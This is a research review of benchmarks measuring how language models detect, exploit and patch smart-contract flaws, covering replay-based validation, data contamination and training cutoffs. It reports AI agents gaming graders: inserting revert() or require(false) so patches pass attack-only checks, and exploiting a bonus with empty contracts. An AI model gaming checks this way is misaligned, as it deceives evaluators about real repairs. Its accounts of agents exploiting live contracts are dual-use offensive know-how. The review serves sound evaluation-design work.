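Bobadilla, Jin and Monperrus could not exploit the other 52 contracts in SmartBugs-Curated. In 30 of them, the flaw was theoretical, because only the owner could trigger it or triggering it did no harm. Nine more had no public function through which an attacker could reach the flaw.

The remaining 13 are less informative about whether the flaws matter. Seven contracts were labelled with the wrong compiler version, which changed how the code behaved, and one needed a version too old for the test software. Three took longer than the hour the researchers allowed. One was a honeypot, a contract that looks vulnerable to trap would-be thieves, and one required the attacker to crack a hash.

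Most of the unexploitable contracts had the same type of flaw. The counts by type are:

| Type of flaw | Labelled contracts | Contracts with a working exploit | Exploits stopped by at least one tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked low-level calls | 52 | 20 | 19 |
| Reentrancy | 31 | 26 | 26 |
| Access control | 18 | 16 | 13 |
| Arithmetic | 15 | 13 | 13 |
| Other | 27 | 16 | 9 |

Solidity's low-level `call` returns `false` if it fails, without cancelling the transaction. A contract that ignores this result may record a payment that never arrived. But ignoring it is often harmless. For example, if an owner's withdrawal of spare funds fails, the owner can try again. Of the 52 contracts labelled with this flaw, 32 had no working exploit.

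Some tools detected a higher share of the unexploitable flaws than of the exploitable ones. SolGPT detected the labelled flaw in 97 of the 143 contracts, but in only 56 of the 91 exploitable ones. If the study counted detections the same way both times, SolGPT detected the other 41 among the 52 unexploitable contracts, a rate of 79%, compared with 62% for the exploitable contracts. The same calculation for TIPS gives 67% and 52%. The large number of unchecked calls probably explains much of the difference, since they leave a simple pattern for a detector to match.

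Labels from professional audits have this problem too. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that sells security audits, reviewed EVMbench's dataset and found at least four flaws labeled high-severity that were not exploitable in practice.

Researchers could find more of these cases by trying to write an exploit for every label, and language models can do some of that work. *Prompt to Pwn* (2025) found that models were useful for exploiting flaws within a single contract, but did clearly worse when an attack involved several contracts or complicated financial steps. EvoPoC has since reproduced most of the real attacks its developers gave it, so checking labels is probably getting easier.

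Harmless flaws make it harder to compare a tool's score with the results of withheld attacks. Suppose a model starts with code like that in SmartBugs-Curated and learns only to check the result of every low-level call. It would remove 36% of the labelled flaws but only 22% of the exploitable ones. If the withheld attacks did not involve unchecked calls, its tool score would rise while the attacks succeeded as often as before. The model would have made real corrections, many of them to code that was already safe in practice. The result would not depend on reward gaming or a blind spot in the tool.

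## Patches and guards replayed on copies of the real chain

Bobadilla, Jin and Monperrus had to write a functional check for each contract by hand, and three bad patches passed because the checks were incomplete. On a fork, researchers can instead replay real users' transactions. Two teams did this in 2026 with attacks from DeFiHackLabs. In June, Huang and colleagues reported how well AI agents patched attacked contracts, as part of CyberChainBench. In August, Bobadilla and colleagues presented InvariantEval, for which people wrote one guard for each attacked contract.

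### AI agents that patch attacked contracts

The patch task in CyberChainBench uses 94 contracts that their owners could have upgraded through a proxy. For each contract, an agent receives the address, the type of flaw, the name of the flawed function and the attack transaction. It can fetch the source code, read the contract's storage as it stood at the time and trace the attack call by call. It then has 30 minutes to write a complete replacement for the contract.

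A validator compiles the patch, replaces the old code with it on a fork of the chain and replays the attack. The attack must revert or earn less than 1% of the original profit. The validator then replays past transactions that called the same function, and all of them must succeed with unchanged behaviour. The patch scores 1 if it meets both conditions and 0 otherwise.

The best score that Huang and colleagues report is 23.4%, or 22 of the 94 cases, for GPT-5.5:

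| Model | Attack blocked | Attack blocked and legitimate transactions preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.4% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.1% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.3% | 19.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.9% | 23.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 21.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 18.1% | 3.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4.3% | 0.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 1.1% | 1.1% |

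Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 93 of the 94 attacks, but only one of its patches also kept the contract working. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that its patches were trivial and broke normal use. Gemini was also the most expensive model, at $21.86 per case compared with $2.31 for GPT-5.5. If blocking the attack had been the only test, Gemini would have ranked first by a wide margin and GPT-5.5 would have ranked sixth. The better models broke contracts too. GPT-5.5 blocked 45 attacks, but in 23 of those cases its patch changed or stopped a legitimate transaction.

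The order of the leading models is uncertain. A breakdown by difficulty in the same paper gives GPT-5.2 a score of 24.5% (23 cases), which would beat the headline figure. Its lower score in the table above may come from an unfinished run, because neither of its figures there matches a whole number of the 94 cases, but both fit a run of 57, with 32 attacks blocked and 10 cases passed. The paper also calls Opus 4.7 the best at patching at one point. With 94 cases, a score of 23.4% has a 95% margin of error of about nine percentage points, so a difference of one or two cases means little.

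In patching, GPT-5.5 passed 19.4% of easy cases, 32.6% of medium ones and 11.1% of hard ones, which contradicts Huang and colleagues' statement that every model did worse as cases got harder. The difficulty labels are estimates of how long the exploit would take to write, which may have little to do with how hard the flaw is to repair. For example, an attacker can exploit a missing permission check with a single call, but a programmer can't add the right check without knowing who should have permission.

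### When the replay is the reward

A patch must meet both conditions because agents inserted `revert()` when patches were scored only on stopping the attack. The bonus that agents collected with empty contracts was part of a different task, writing attacks. Huang and colleagues dropped that bonus, and an attack is now scored only on the fraction of the original profit it reproduces.

They don't report how often agents used either shortcut, but the agents found both without being trained on these scores. Training on the scores would probably make such shortcuts more common, because it would reinforce any that worked.

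The instructions for the patch task may also have encouraged bad patches. According to them, a patch that blocks the exploit but breaks normal operations earns "only partial credit", although the scoring rule gives it none. An agent that relied on this and couldn't find a proper repair would have had a reason to submit `revert()`.

The replay in CyberChainBench is not a withheld test, because agents receive the attack transaction, can run the validator as often as time allows, and keep the score of their best attempt. They are optimising against the replay, much as a model in training optimises against Slither. The validator replays only the original attack, so a patch like the ban on 2²⁵⁵ in the BeautyChain example would earn full marks. Some of the 22 successes may be incomplete repairs.

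Researchers could turn the validator into a withheld test with few changes. They could let agents replay half of the legitimate transactions, then grade the patches on the other half and on variants of the attack that the agents never saw.

Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Copying*, keep their grading tests private in this way, though they don't use forks. Their benchmark, ReCast, rebuilds 203 incidents and audit findings as local systems of 2 to 22 contracts. Before adding a patch task, they confirm that each attack works on the unpatched code and that a reference repair passes the grading, while the unpatched code and a repair that rejects normal calls both fail.

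Six models each attempted 305 of these patch tasks and succeeded on 32.5% to 62.3%. Scoring patches only on whether they blocked the attack would have raised the models' scores by 10.2 to 13.4 percentage points. In CyberChainBench, the same change would raise GPT-5.5's score by 24.5 points. The two benchmarks used different models and contracts, so this comparison doesn't show that private tests caused the smaller gap. Real transaction histories may simply be harder to satisfy than tests written for a small reconstruction.

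ReCast also shows that an attack is easier to disguise than a repair. Peng, Huang and colleagues made new versions of each system by adding requirements, such as having to register before making a deposit. The old attack script then fails until someone adapts it, but the old repair often still works. Giving two models a published answer raised their success rate for patches by 21.3 points, both on the original systems and on systems with two added requirements. Adding requirements in this way would therefore not stop a model from passing with a repair it remembered.

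### Project tests instead of real transactions

EVMbench's patch mode also checks that a fix blocks the exploit without breaking the project, but it doesn't use a copy of the chain. After an agent edits the project's code, the original tests must still pass and tests that carry out the exploit must fail. The flaws come from Code4rena audits, so attackers may never have exploited them, and the grading includes no transactions from real users.

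GPT-5.2 scored 90.2% in this mode with a hint about which mechanism was broken, according to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*. In CyberChainBench, the same model was told which function was flawed and the type of flaw, and could study the attack itself, but scored at most 24.5%.

Part of the difference may come from the tests, because a transaction history includes uses that a project's developers didn't think to test. But the flaws differ too, and GPT-5.2 may have already seen some of the answers to EVMbench. About 36 of EVMbench's 40 projects date from before August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Running both a project's own tests and its users' past transactions on the same patches would show how much the choice of test matters.

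### One guard for each attack

For InvariantEval, two researchers independently spent up to eight hours on each attack, trying to write one condition that would have stopped it. They could read the source code, the reproduction and any public analysis of the theft. A third researcher settled disagreements. On a fork, each of the 28 resulting guards stopped both the DeFiHackLabs reproduction and the thief's real transaction.

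Bobadilla and colleagues acknowledge that this perfect result follows from how they built the set. They failed to write a working guard for another 25 attacks, so the success rate is closer to 28 out of 53. They had limited time and limited knowledge of each project, so working guards may still exist for those 25.

Of the guards that worked, eight limit prices or the terms of a trade, and six protect token supplies or balances. Four restrict who may call a function, and another four control interactions with other contracts, three of them by preventing reentrancy. The remaining six deal with arithmetic, the rules of a particular service, unchecked inputs and faulty setup.

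The guard for JokInTheBox, which lost about $34,000 in June 2024, is a good example of a rule specific to one service. Its contract let users withdraw tokens that they had deposited as a stake, but didn't check whether they had already withdrawn them. The guard adds the check:

```solidity
require(!currentStake.unstaked, "Stake already unstaked");
```

Unlike a static analyser, a replay doesn't need a rule that a stake can be withdrawn only once, because the thief's repeated withdrawal either pays out or fails.

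### What the guards did to past transactions

Bobadilla and colleagues then replayed 108,637 transactions from before the attacks, using the PondeReplay method, which compares traces with and without the guard. The guards left 106,815 of them (98.3%) unchanged and altered 1,526 (1.4%). The other 296 were inconclusive, mostly because of differences in gas or in the order of events within a busy block. The guard made no difference to the replay in 291 of those.

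The 98.3% mostly reflects two contracts, BeautyChain and a token called grok, which supplied 93% of the transactions and whose guards changed only four of them. Across the other contracts, the guards preserved about 80% of transactions. That lower figure is a better indication of the risk for a developer deciding whether to add a guard.

Bobadilla and colleagues inspected the changed transactions and gave a reason for each contract. Their results add up as follows:

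| Reason for the change | Transactions | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| The guard was too strict for honest users | 969 | QTN, Yearn, HoppyFrog, Inverse Finance, grok |
| The caller used the contract in a way its design did not allow, but without malice | 467 | Nimbus, OMPx |
| The transaction was an earlier attack or a rescue | 90 | Anyswap, APEMAGA, Opyn |

Yearn pools users' deposits and invests them. Its DAI vault lost about $11 million in February 2021 in an attack that involved the function `earn`. The guard allowed only Yearn's governance address to call that function. This stopped the attack, but it also stopped 88 of the 93 earlier calls. All 88 came from one account, an automated "keeper" that Yearn's vault relied on for routine work. A guard could have made an exception for it:

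```solidity
require(msg.sender == governance);                          // the study's guard
require(msg.sender == governance || msg.sender == keeper);  // constructed
```

The researchers could not have learned from the attack that the keeper existed. They missed it even after reading the code and the published analyses, but the replay immediately revealed the mistake.

The guard for Inverse Finance, a lending service that lost $1.26 million in June 2022, rejected any price more than 10% away from a reference value taken from Curve, an exchange. The attacker had used a flash loan to push the price far outside that range. But prices also moved by more than 10% in normal trading, so the guard changed 41 of 49 earlier calls, all legitimate price readings.

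Suppose the reference value is $100, honest prices sometimes reach $115 and the attack requires a price of $300. A band of 50% would stop the attack and accept the honest prices. But it would also let an attacker move the price further than a narrower band would, which could allow a smaller theft. Replaying one theft and past prices can therefore show that a band is too narrow, but it can't show that a wider one is safe.

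In other cases, it is unclear whether the guard did any harm. Nimbus ran an exchange whose pools were meant to keep the product of their two reserves from falling. The vulnerable code enforced this rule badly, and the guard enforced it properly. The guard changed 466 of 862 past calls, mostly from ordinary traders who had unknowingly benefited from the error. Bobadilla and colleagues count these calls as misuse. If they count as honest use, the number of honest transactions changed by all the guards rises from 969 to 1,436.

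Past transactions can also include attacks. Of the 11 earlier calls to the vulnerable function in APEMAGA, a token project, 10 exploited the same flaw as the documented attack, so a correct guard should stop them. At Anyswap, some of the changed transactions came from a friendly hacker who used the flaw to move money to safety. In CyberChainBench, Huang and colleagues treat past successful calls to the same function as legitimate, so a correct patch scores zero if even one of those calls was an attack.

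Applying CyberChainBench's strict rule to these guards shows roughly how demanding the rule is. Of the 28 contracts, 22 had earlier transactions to replay, and 12 of those 22 guards changed none of them. A careful scorer would exclude the three contracts where the guard changed only attacks and rescues, which makes it 12 of 19. So even guards that experts wrote with hours of preparation would often fail. The comparison with the agents' 23.4% is loose, because the contracts are different and the experts had already set aside the attacks they couldn't stop.

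The other six contracts, including WIFCOIN, which lost about $13.2 million, had no earlier transactions that reached the guarded function. Replay therefore could not test whether the guard preserved normal use, and a guard that rejected every call would have performed equally well. A withheld test would need handwritten functional tests for contracts like these.

### Guards written by tools

Bobadilla and colleagues also checked whether existing tools could produce the same guards. They managed to run InvCon, InvCon+ and FLAMES on these contracts.

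InvCon and its successor, InvCon+, fill templates such as "X equals Y" with a contract's variables and discard any statement that a past transaction contradicts. For a token, one surviving statement might be that all balances add up to the total supply. InvCon stops there, but InvCon+ then tries to prove each surviving statement from the code, because a pattern in past transactions may not hold in future ones (Liu, Zhang and Li, 2024, *Automated Invariant Generation for Solidity Smart Contracts*).

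That proof makes a statement more reliable but can make it useless as a guard. If the code of `withdraw` guarantees that a condition holds afterwards, the condition also holds after an attack, so enforcing it won't stop the attack. Enforcing it can still help if the proof simplifies how the blockchain works, for example by ignoring overflow. Liu and colleagues tested InvCon+ on 361 ordinary tokens and 10 contracts for collectible tokens, and report that its invariants can protect tokens from common flaws. The attacks in InvariantEval are more varied.

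*FLAMES* (Eshghie, Morello and colleagues, 2025) doesn't need past transactions. The researchers trained CodeLlama, an open programming model with 7 billion parameters, to restore conditions they had blanked out of `require` statements in real contracts. They trained one version on 20,000 examples and another on 100,000. To protect a new function, FLAMES puts an empty `require` at the function's start, end or both, and the model fills in the condition.

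FLAMES was tested on a version of the sb-heists collection with 108 exploits. The best configuration stopped 22 exploits while passing the functional tests, compared with 16 for CodeLlama without the extra training. With the larger training set, FLAMES wrote guards for 324 combinations of contract and placement. Of these, 220 preserved the contract's functions, but only 63 of the 220 also stopped the exploit. In one contract with a reentrancy flaw, FLAMES added a check that the withdrawal was above zero, which both honest users and attackers satisfy.

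In InvariantEval, only FLAMES produced any of the reference guards, and it produced just two of the 28:

| Tool | Contracts with at least one guard for the vulnerable function | Reference guards found |
|---|---|---|
| InvCon | 13 | 0 |
| InvCon+ | 24 | 0 |
| FLAMES | 28 | 2 |

One of the two was for APEMAGA, which Eshghie and colleagues had already used as their demonstration. APEMAGA's `family` function let anyone destroy almost all the tokens in somebody else's account. FLAMES added a check that the caller owned the account, and the attack failed on a fork. The team had picked an incident that an invariant could prevent, and they knew from the published fix where to put it, so this success is weak evidence of how FLAMES would do on an unfamiliar contract.

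The other was the Inverse Finance guard, which changed 41 of 49 legitimate price readings. FLAMES got credit for reproducing this guard even though it would have made the service nearly unusable.

This happened because Bobadilla and colleagues compared the tools' guards with their own instead of replaying attacks. They explain that the tools' output wasn't specific enough to turn into a modified contract. Matching may therefore underestimate the tools as well. If a tool had proposed a wider price band that stopped the attack and let legitimate readings through, it would have counted as a failure.

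The tools recovered two of 28 reference guards, but that figure doesn't measure how many attacks they could have stopped. There is some reason to think that replay would give a higher figure. Chen, Liu and colleagues tested guards against attack transactions and found that combinations of Trace2Inv's templates blocked up to 23 of 27 attacks. They studied different attacks and a different tool, so the size of any underestimate remains unknown.

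### What a one-sided replay rewards

FLAMES sometimes filled the blank with `false`. The resulting `require(false)` makes the function revert on every call, like the `revert()` patches in CyberChainBench. The version trained on five times as much data did this 20 times, no less often than the version trained on less. Eshghie and colleagues ran functional tests, which would fail on such a guard wherever they called the function. A test that ran only the exploit would have counted many of these guards as successes.

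The same problem affects other languages. SEC-bench, a set of 300 repair tasks in C and C++, supplies one exploit per flaw. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the tasks under the original checks. It warns that a patch could pass by suppressing the exploit's crash even if it breaks the program, and that the model may have memorized the official fix. Near-perfect scores of this kind are possible with almost no working repairs, as Gemini's 98.9% in CyberChainBench shows.

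A function that refuses every call would pass both an attack-only replay and a static analyser, so adding historical attacks to a Slither reward would still leave an incentive to remove functions. The attacks would help catch flaws that Slither can't recognise in working code, such as the double withdrawal at JokInTheBox or a price that a trader can manipulate, because the attack would still make money.

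Replaying honest transactions removes most of a model's incentive to write code that refuses calls, and it can reveal mistakes that neither an analyser nor an attack would expose, like the guard that locked out Yearn's keeper. But it covers only the functions that people had used before the attack. Someone also has to separate honest transactions from earlier thefts, or a model could lose points for a correct repair and learn to leave the flaw in place.

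## Comparisons before and after the training cutoff

DeFiHackLabs is public, so nobody can withhold it completely from models. A model's training data may already contain its test cases or descriptions of them, which is called contamination. Researchers can look for contamination by comparing the model's results on attacks from before and after its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing.

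### How a public test leaks

A model's training data may include accounts of an attack and its repair. If a researcher asks for a function called `batchTransfer`, the name may lead a model trained on accounts of the BeautyChain theft to add the missing bound. The replayed attack then fails, but the model has only reproduced one known repair. It might still leave out the bound in a payment function that nobody has written about. Memorisation can also make a model's results worse, because the flawed code is as public as the repair and the model may copy it.

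Developers may also train on the attacks, either by adding them to the reward or by fine-tuning on repaired versions of the contracts. This trains the model to avoid the specific flaws being tested, so its score will probably rise more on those cases than on new designs.

Even developers who never train on the attacks may use them to choose which saved copy of a model to release. Suppose they have 20 copies, each of which writes contracts that withstand 70% of attacks, and they test every copy on the same 100 attacks. If the copies' errors are independent, the best one will score about 79% on average through luck alone, but it would average 70% on new attacks. Copies from one training run share many mistakes, which reduces the effect, but a team that checks the score after every change can easily make more than 20 comparisons.

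Contamination distorts the results less when researchers compare a model before and after training on a tool reward, because both versions learned from the same descriptions of the attacks. It still matters if the model has memorized most of the fixes, since a model whose contracts already withstand 95 of 100 old attacks has little room to show improvement.

### The 2025 split in CyberChainBench

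Huang and colleagues compared results on 455 attacks from before 2025 with results on 86 attacks from 2025 onwards. In the detection task, an agent has to name both the flawed function and the type of flaw. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 36.3% on the older attacks to 20.9% on the newer ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 39.1% to 26.7%. The 95% margin of error on each drop is about 10 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

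Scores for writing exploits and patches fell by only about 2 to 6 points. Opus 4.7's exploit score fell from 44.9% to 38.8%. That task used 200 cases, and the model's overall score of 42.3% implies that about 85 of them were from 2025 or later. With so few cases, a fall of 6 points could easily be chance. The patch task had only 94 cases, so a small gap there is even harder to interpret.

Huang and colleagues suggest that public accounts of a theft help more with naming a flaw than with writing new code. The task design may also contribute. Agents receive the function and the type of flaw when they write exploits and patches, so remembering them gives no advantage.

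According to the paper, all 86 newer attacks came after the knowledge cutoff of every model tested. The developers' own dates contradict this. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives dates for the two Claude models, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* page and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* page give dates for those models, and OpenZeppelin gives one for GPT-5.2:

| Model | Stated cutoff |
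|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 December 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 |

The claim roughly holds for Gemini 3.1 Pro but not for the other four. Opus 4.7's training data could have included reports of nearly every theft of 2025. If such reports were the main reason for the higher scores on older cases, Opus 4.7's score should have fallen much less than Gemini's. Instead, it fell slightly more, by 15.4 points compared with 12.4.

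Contamination could still explain part of the fall, because older thefts have had more time to attract discussion. A model's training data may contain many more accounts of a theft from 2021 than of one shortly before its cutoff. Anthropic distinguishes the date when a model's training data ends from the date up to which its knowledge is most reliable, which are July 2025 and January 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even so, Opus 4.7 would have had more information about 2025 than Gemini, so the two falls suggest that the newer cases also differ in other ways.

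### Newer cases may be harder

The difficulty ratings in CyberChainBench don't explain the fall in Opus 4.7's score. The model detected 26.2% of flaws in the cases rated hard, so even if all 86 newer cases were hard, its expected score would be about 26%, not 20.9%. However, the ratings estimate how long an exploit takes to write, and a flaw that is quick to exploit may be hard to find. The newer cases might include more contracts without published source code, which make up 21% of the whole set, and might include more of the accounting errors that models often mistake for price manipulation. A fairer comparison would match old and new cases on source code availability and type of flaw.

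New cases can also be easier. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* tested eight agent configurations on 22 thefts that happened after every model's release. Seven detected a larger share of the flaws behind these thefts than of the older audit findings in EVMbench. Opus 4.6 detected 65.0% of the new flaws, up from 47.5% of the older ones, and GPT-5.3-Codex at high reasoning effort went from 22.5% to 59.1%. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse, falling from 37.5% to 30.0%. These results don't rule out contamination in EVMbench, because the tasks differ in that an EVMbench project may have several flaws to find, while each theft had just one.

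*Perish or Flourish?* (2026), a study of ordinary programming, accounts better for task difficulty. It sorted programming tasks by release date and tested GPT-4o on them in four languages. In Java, the model solved 52.0% of the tasks released before its cutoff but only 32.8% of the later ones. In Scala, its success rate was 35.8% before the cutoff and 21.6% after it. The rates for OCaml and Haskell, which are rarer in training data, stayed steady. If the later tasks had just been harder, scores should have fallen in all four languages, though the OCaml and Haskell scores were already low and had less room to fall.

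Outdated knowledge may also explain lower scores after the cutoff. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, found that 32 of 38 models scored lower on cases from after their cutoffs than on the full set, and it attributes this to both contamination and obsolete knowledge. A model that has never read about a new type of exchange might write unsafe code for it. A test of new designs should count that as a real weakness, even though it has nothing to do with remembering old attacks.

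### SCONE-bench

Other researchers have tested whether agents can exploit contracts attacked after the models' cutoffs. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project run by Anthropic and the research programme MATS, published SCONE-bench, a set of 405 contracts from DeFiHackLabs. An agent gets the contract's source code and information about its balances, but no description of the flaw. It has 60 minutes to write an exploit that makes a profit of at least 0.1 ether, or 0.1 of the chain's native currency, on a fork of the blockchain. Each model gets eight attempts and needs only one success.

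Ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts (51.1%). For the newer attacks, Xiao and colleagues counted only those after 1 March 2025, or after 1 June 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5. The March set had 34 contracts, according to CyberInsider, a security news site. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these (55.9%). Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of the 20 contracts attacked after 1 June.

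The success rate did not fall on newer contracts, but there were only 34 of them, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 70%. The cutoffs are also doubtful, because Anthropic now says that the training data for Opus 4.5 extends to August 2025 and the data for Sonnet 4.5 to July. The models could therefore have read about some of the thefts counted as new.

Xiao and colleagues also ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found the same two previously unknown flaws. One contract had a function that was supposed to estimate a user's rewards but credited them instead, so anyone could call it repeatedly and sell the tokens. The other let a caller collect fees meant for a token's creator if the creator had not named a recipient. A real attacker exploited the second flaw four days after the agents found it. The models can't have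 remembered these attacks, because nobody had carried them out yet. The experiment can't provide a success rate, though, because nobody knows how many of the other contracts were exploitable.

In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues updated SCONE-bench with 12 attacks reported after 1 January 2026 (*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*). Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12, again with eight attempts at each. It was the only model to exploit Makina, and only it and Opus 4.7 exploited Truebit. A perfect score on 12 cases is still compatible with a true success rate of about 75%, but it leaves little doubt that the model could exploit contracts without having read about the thefts.

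The theft from Truebit was recent, but it exploited an unchecked overflow in old code, as Gattermayer and colleagues recorded. The flawed source code could have been in a model's training data years before anyone wrote about the attack. Researchers testing generated code should check when the contract was published as well as when the theft occurred.

### Why another study found no successful exploits

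In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (March 2026), by contrast, five agents each tried to exploit the contracts from the same 22 new thefts used in the paper's detection test, and all 110 attempts failed. Each attempt ran on a fork of the blockchain from one block before the real attack, could last up to six hours, and succeeded only if it made a net profit. Most agents spent their time reading code and querying the blockchain without settling on a plan, and some gave up after repeated failed transactions.

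The main differences between the studies are:

| Study | New cases | Attempts | Help for the agent | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, December 2025 | 34 (20 for Opus 4.5) | 8 | Source code, balances, large starting funds, tool for finding trades | 13 of 20 |
| SCONE-bench, May 2026 | 12 | 8 | Updated version of the same benchmark | 12 of 12 |
| *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* | 22 | Usually 1 | Fork, access to blockchain data, Foundry | 0 of 22 |

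Hints don't explain the difference from SCONE-bench, because neither study revealed the flaw to agents. They help explain why agents did better in some other tests. In CyberChainBench, where agents know which function is flawed and the type of flaw, Opus 4.6 recovered an average of 37.4% of the original profit. Without those hints, the same model reproduced none of the 22 new thefts. In EVMbench's own experiments, a hint about the mechanism raised GPT-5.2's exploit score from 62.5% to 76.4%, and further hints about the grading raised it to 95.8%.

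The time limit doesn't explain the difference either, since the agents that failed had six times as long as those in SCONE-bench. The number of attempts explains some of it. If every attempt at every contract had the same chance of success, succeeding on 13 of 20 contracts with eight attempts each would imply a chance of about 12% per attempt. At that rate, 110 single attempts should still have produced about 13 successes.

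Tools and starting money probably matter more. In SCONE-bench, the agent starts with a million units of the blockchain's currency and has a program that finds the best route for a trade. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, the agent had to get its own tokens for the attack, often through flash loans, and find its own way to sell the proceeds.

Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, provide evidence that such help matters. Their system, A1, gives a model plenty of starting funds and a library that handles trades. One of their cases was a theft from Aventa in April 2025, after the January 2025 cutoffs of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model exploited the contract in both of its runs, testing its code at most five times per run. Both models are older than all five that failed in 2026, but the contract was different and possibly easier, so the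 comparison is only suggestive.

The setup in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* may also have lowered the agents' scores. The re-evaluation's best run of GPT-5.3-Codex scored 49.7% on EVMBench's original exploit tasks, whereas OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports 71.0% for the same model. The re-evaluation accessed its models through OpenRouter, an intermediary, and acknowledges that such services may supply a different model from the one requested. Most configurations also ran only once, so chance may account for part of the gap.

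Newer models are better at exploitation. Xiao and colleagues report that the share of newer contracts in their study that agents exploited rose from 2% to 56% in a year. That improvement helps explain Mythos Preview's perfect score. It doesn't explain the 110 failures, because Opus 4.6 failed on every case after the older Opus 4.5 had succeeded on 13 of 20. The failures are therefore better evidence about that setup than about how well models can exploit contracts they have never seen.

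### From attackers to code generators

All of these smart-contract studies measure how well models find, exploit or repair flaws in code that people wrote. They are only indirect evidence about whether models write safe code, partly because memory helps differently with that task. A model can detect an old flaw just by remembering which function contained it, but to write safe code it has to recognise that a request calls for the same protection. We therefore can't infer from the 15-point fall in detection for Opus 4.7 how much contamination would raise a code generator's score.

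Researchers could test for contamination by asking a model to rewrite functions from contracts attacked before and after its training cutoff, then replaying the attacks on the rewritten code. They should run the same tasks on a second model whose cutoff predates both sets of attacks. If both models do worse on the functions from the later attacks, those functions are probably harder. If only the first model does worse on them, contamination is more likely.

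### Keeping a test withheld

Attacks that postdate a model's training cutoff are the easiest remedy to check, but later models may have trained on reports of them. OpenAI's *Models* page gives 30 April 2026 as the cutoff for GPT-6 Astra, so its training data could include reports of all 22 thefts in the March study, *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*. New sets are also small. That study used two public archives to collect thefts that occurred within about three weeks, while the SCONE-bench update had only 12 for the first months of 2026. Researchers would need roughly 80 independent outputs before training and 80 after to detect a rise from 20% to 40% in the share that are exploitable.

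An older model would provide more cases. SmartCoder-R1 started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which came out in 2024, so all 86 of the newer attacks in CyberChainBench happened after the base model's release. Researchers would still have to check the contracts and worked examples they added during later training. The results would come from a small, old model, but they would show whether training on a tool reward can produce gaming, with little risk that the model had read about the attacks.

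Private cases can stay useful as tests for longer. Huang and colleagues suggest obtaining incidents through private channels or constructing new flaws, and OpenZeppelin recommends using undisclosed vulnerabilities. Auditors have a good supply of these because they find many flaws before contracts go live. But outsiders can't check a private test, and OpenZeppelin found the four invalid flaws in EVMbench because the dataset was public. Running private cases on a company's hosted model also sends them to that company, so researchers would need an agreement that it won't train on them.

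EVMbench uses a weaker precaution, a canary string, which is a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find its files and remove them from training data. The string only works if developers filter for it, and, as OpenZeppelin points out, it does nothing about audit reports that models have already been trained on.

Altered versions of old attacks can work if they require a different repair. Changing names or adding unrelated steps is not enough. In ReCast, published answers still helped models patch systems to which the researchers had added new requirements. For BeautyChain, a better variant would add a tip chosen by the caller:

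```solidity
uint256 amount = cnt * _value + _tip;   // constructed
```

Under the old compiler, a thief could name two receivers, a value of 2²⁵⁵ − 1 and a tip of 2. The value passes the published bound because multiplying it by the two receivers gives 2²⁵⁶ − 2, which does not wrap. Adding the tip then makes the total 2²⁵⁶, which wraps to 0. A model that has only memorized the famous repair would fail this test because it would not generalize the overflow check to the addition.

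Even with these measures, developers can still choose a model by its score on the test, which inflates the reported score. Limiting how often they see the score reduces this bias. In the example with 100 attacks and a true success rate of 70%, the best of 20 copies scores about 9 points too high on average, the best of five about 5 points and the best of two about 3. Developers can avoid the bias by using one set of attacks to choose a copy and reporting its score on another. For a study of tool rewards, researchers could decide before training which two copies they will compare, test each once with the withheld attacks, and use new attacks for the next study.

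## Which failures the collections contain and which they leave out

The reproductions in DeFiHackLabs would test only for mistakes that thieves have exploited in attacks that volunteers have rebuilt, even if the model had never read about any of those attacks. Researchers also discard most of the files, because a fair replay usually needs the contract's source code and a record of honest use as well as an attack.

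### From hundreds of files to dozens of tests

CyberChainBench and InvariantEval both started from DeFiHackLabs and lost most of their cases along the way:

| Study | Requirement | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| CyberChainBench | Reproduction in DeFiHackLabs, March 2026 | 690 |
| | Not a duplicate, and details resolved | 541 |
| | Contract behind a proxy | 153 |
| | Published source code | 122 |
| | Earlier legitimate call to the same function | 94 |
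| InvariantEval | Attack in DeFiHackLabs, August 2026 | 871 |
| | On Ethereum | 359 |
| | Guard that stops the attack | 28 |

Huang and colleagues report removing 29 cases in the last step for CyberChainBench, which would leave 93, but they give the total as 94.

The study was limited to proxies because the owner of any other contract could not have installed a patch. A withheld test does not need this limit, because researchers can replace the code at any address on a fork. Of the 541 cases, 425 have published source code. If as large a share of these had usable earlier calls as among the proxies, about 325 would qualify, more than three times as many as the study used. Some would take extra work, because Solidity can write values set in the constructor into the bytecode, and Foundry's *etch* command would leave those values unset.

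InvariantEval is a narrower sample. Bobadilla and colleagues used only Ethereum attacks so that every replay would run in the same environment. They do not explain how they chose 53 attacks from the 359. They then dropped the 25 for which they could not write a working guard, which biases the set towards flaws that a short condition or a lock can fix. A model's code could withstand all 28 remaining attacks and the model could still do badly on flaws that require a redesign.

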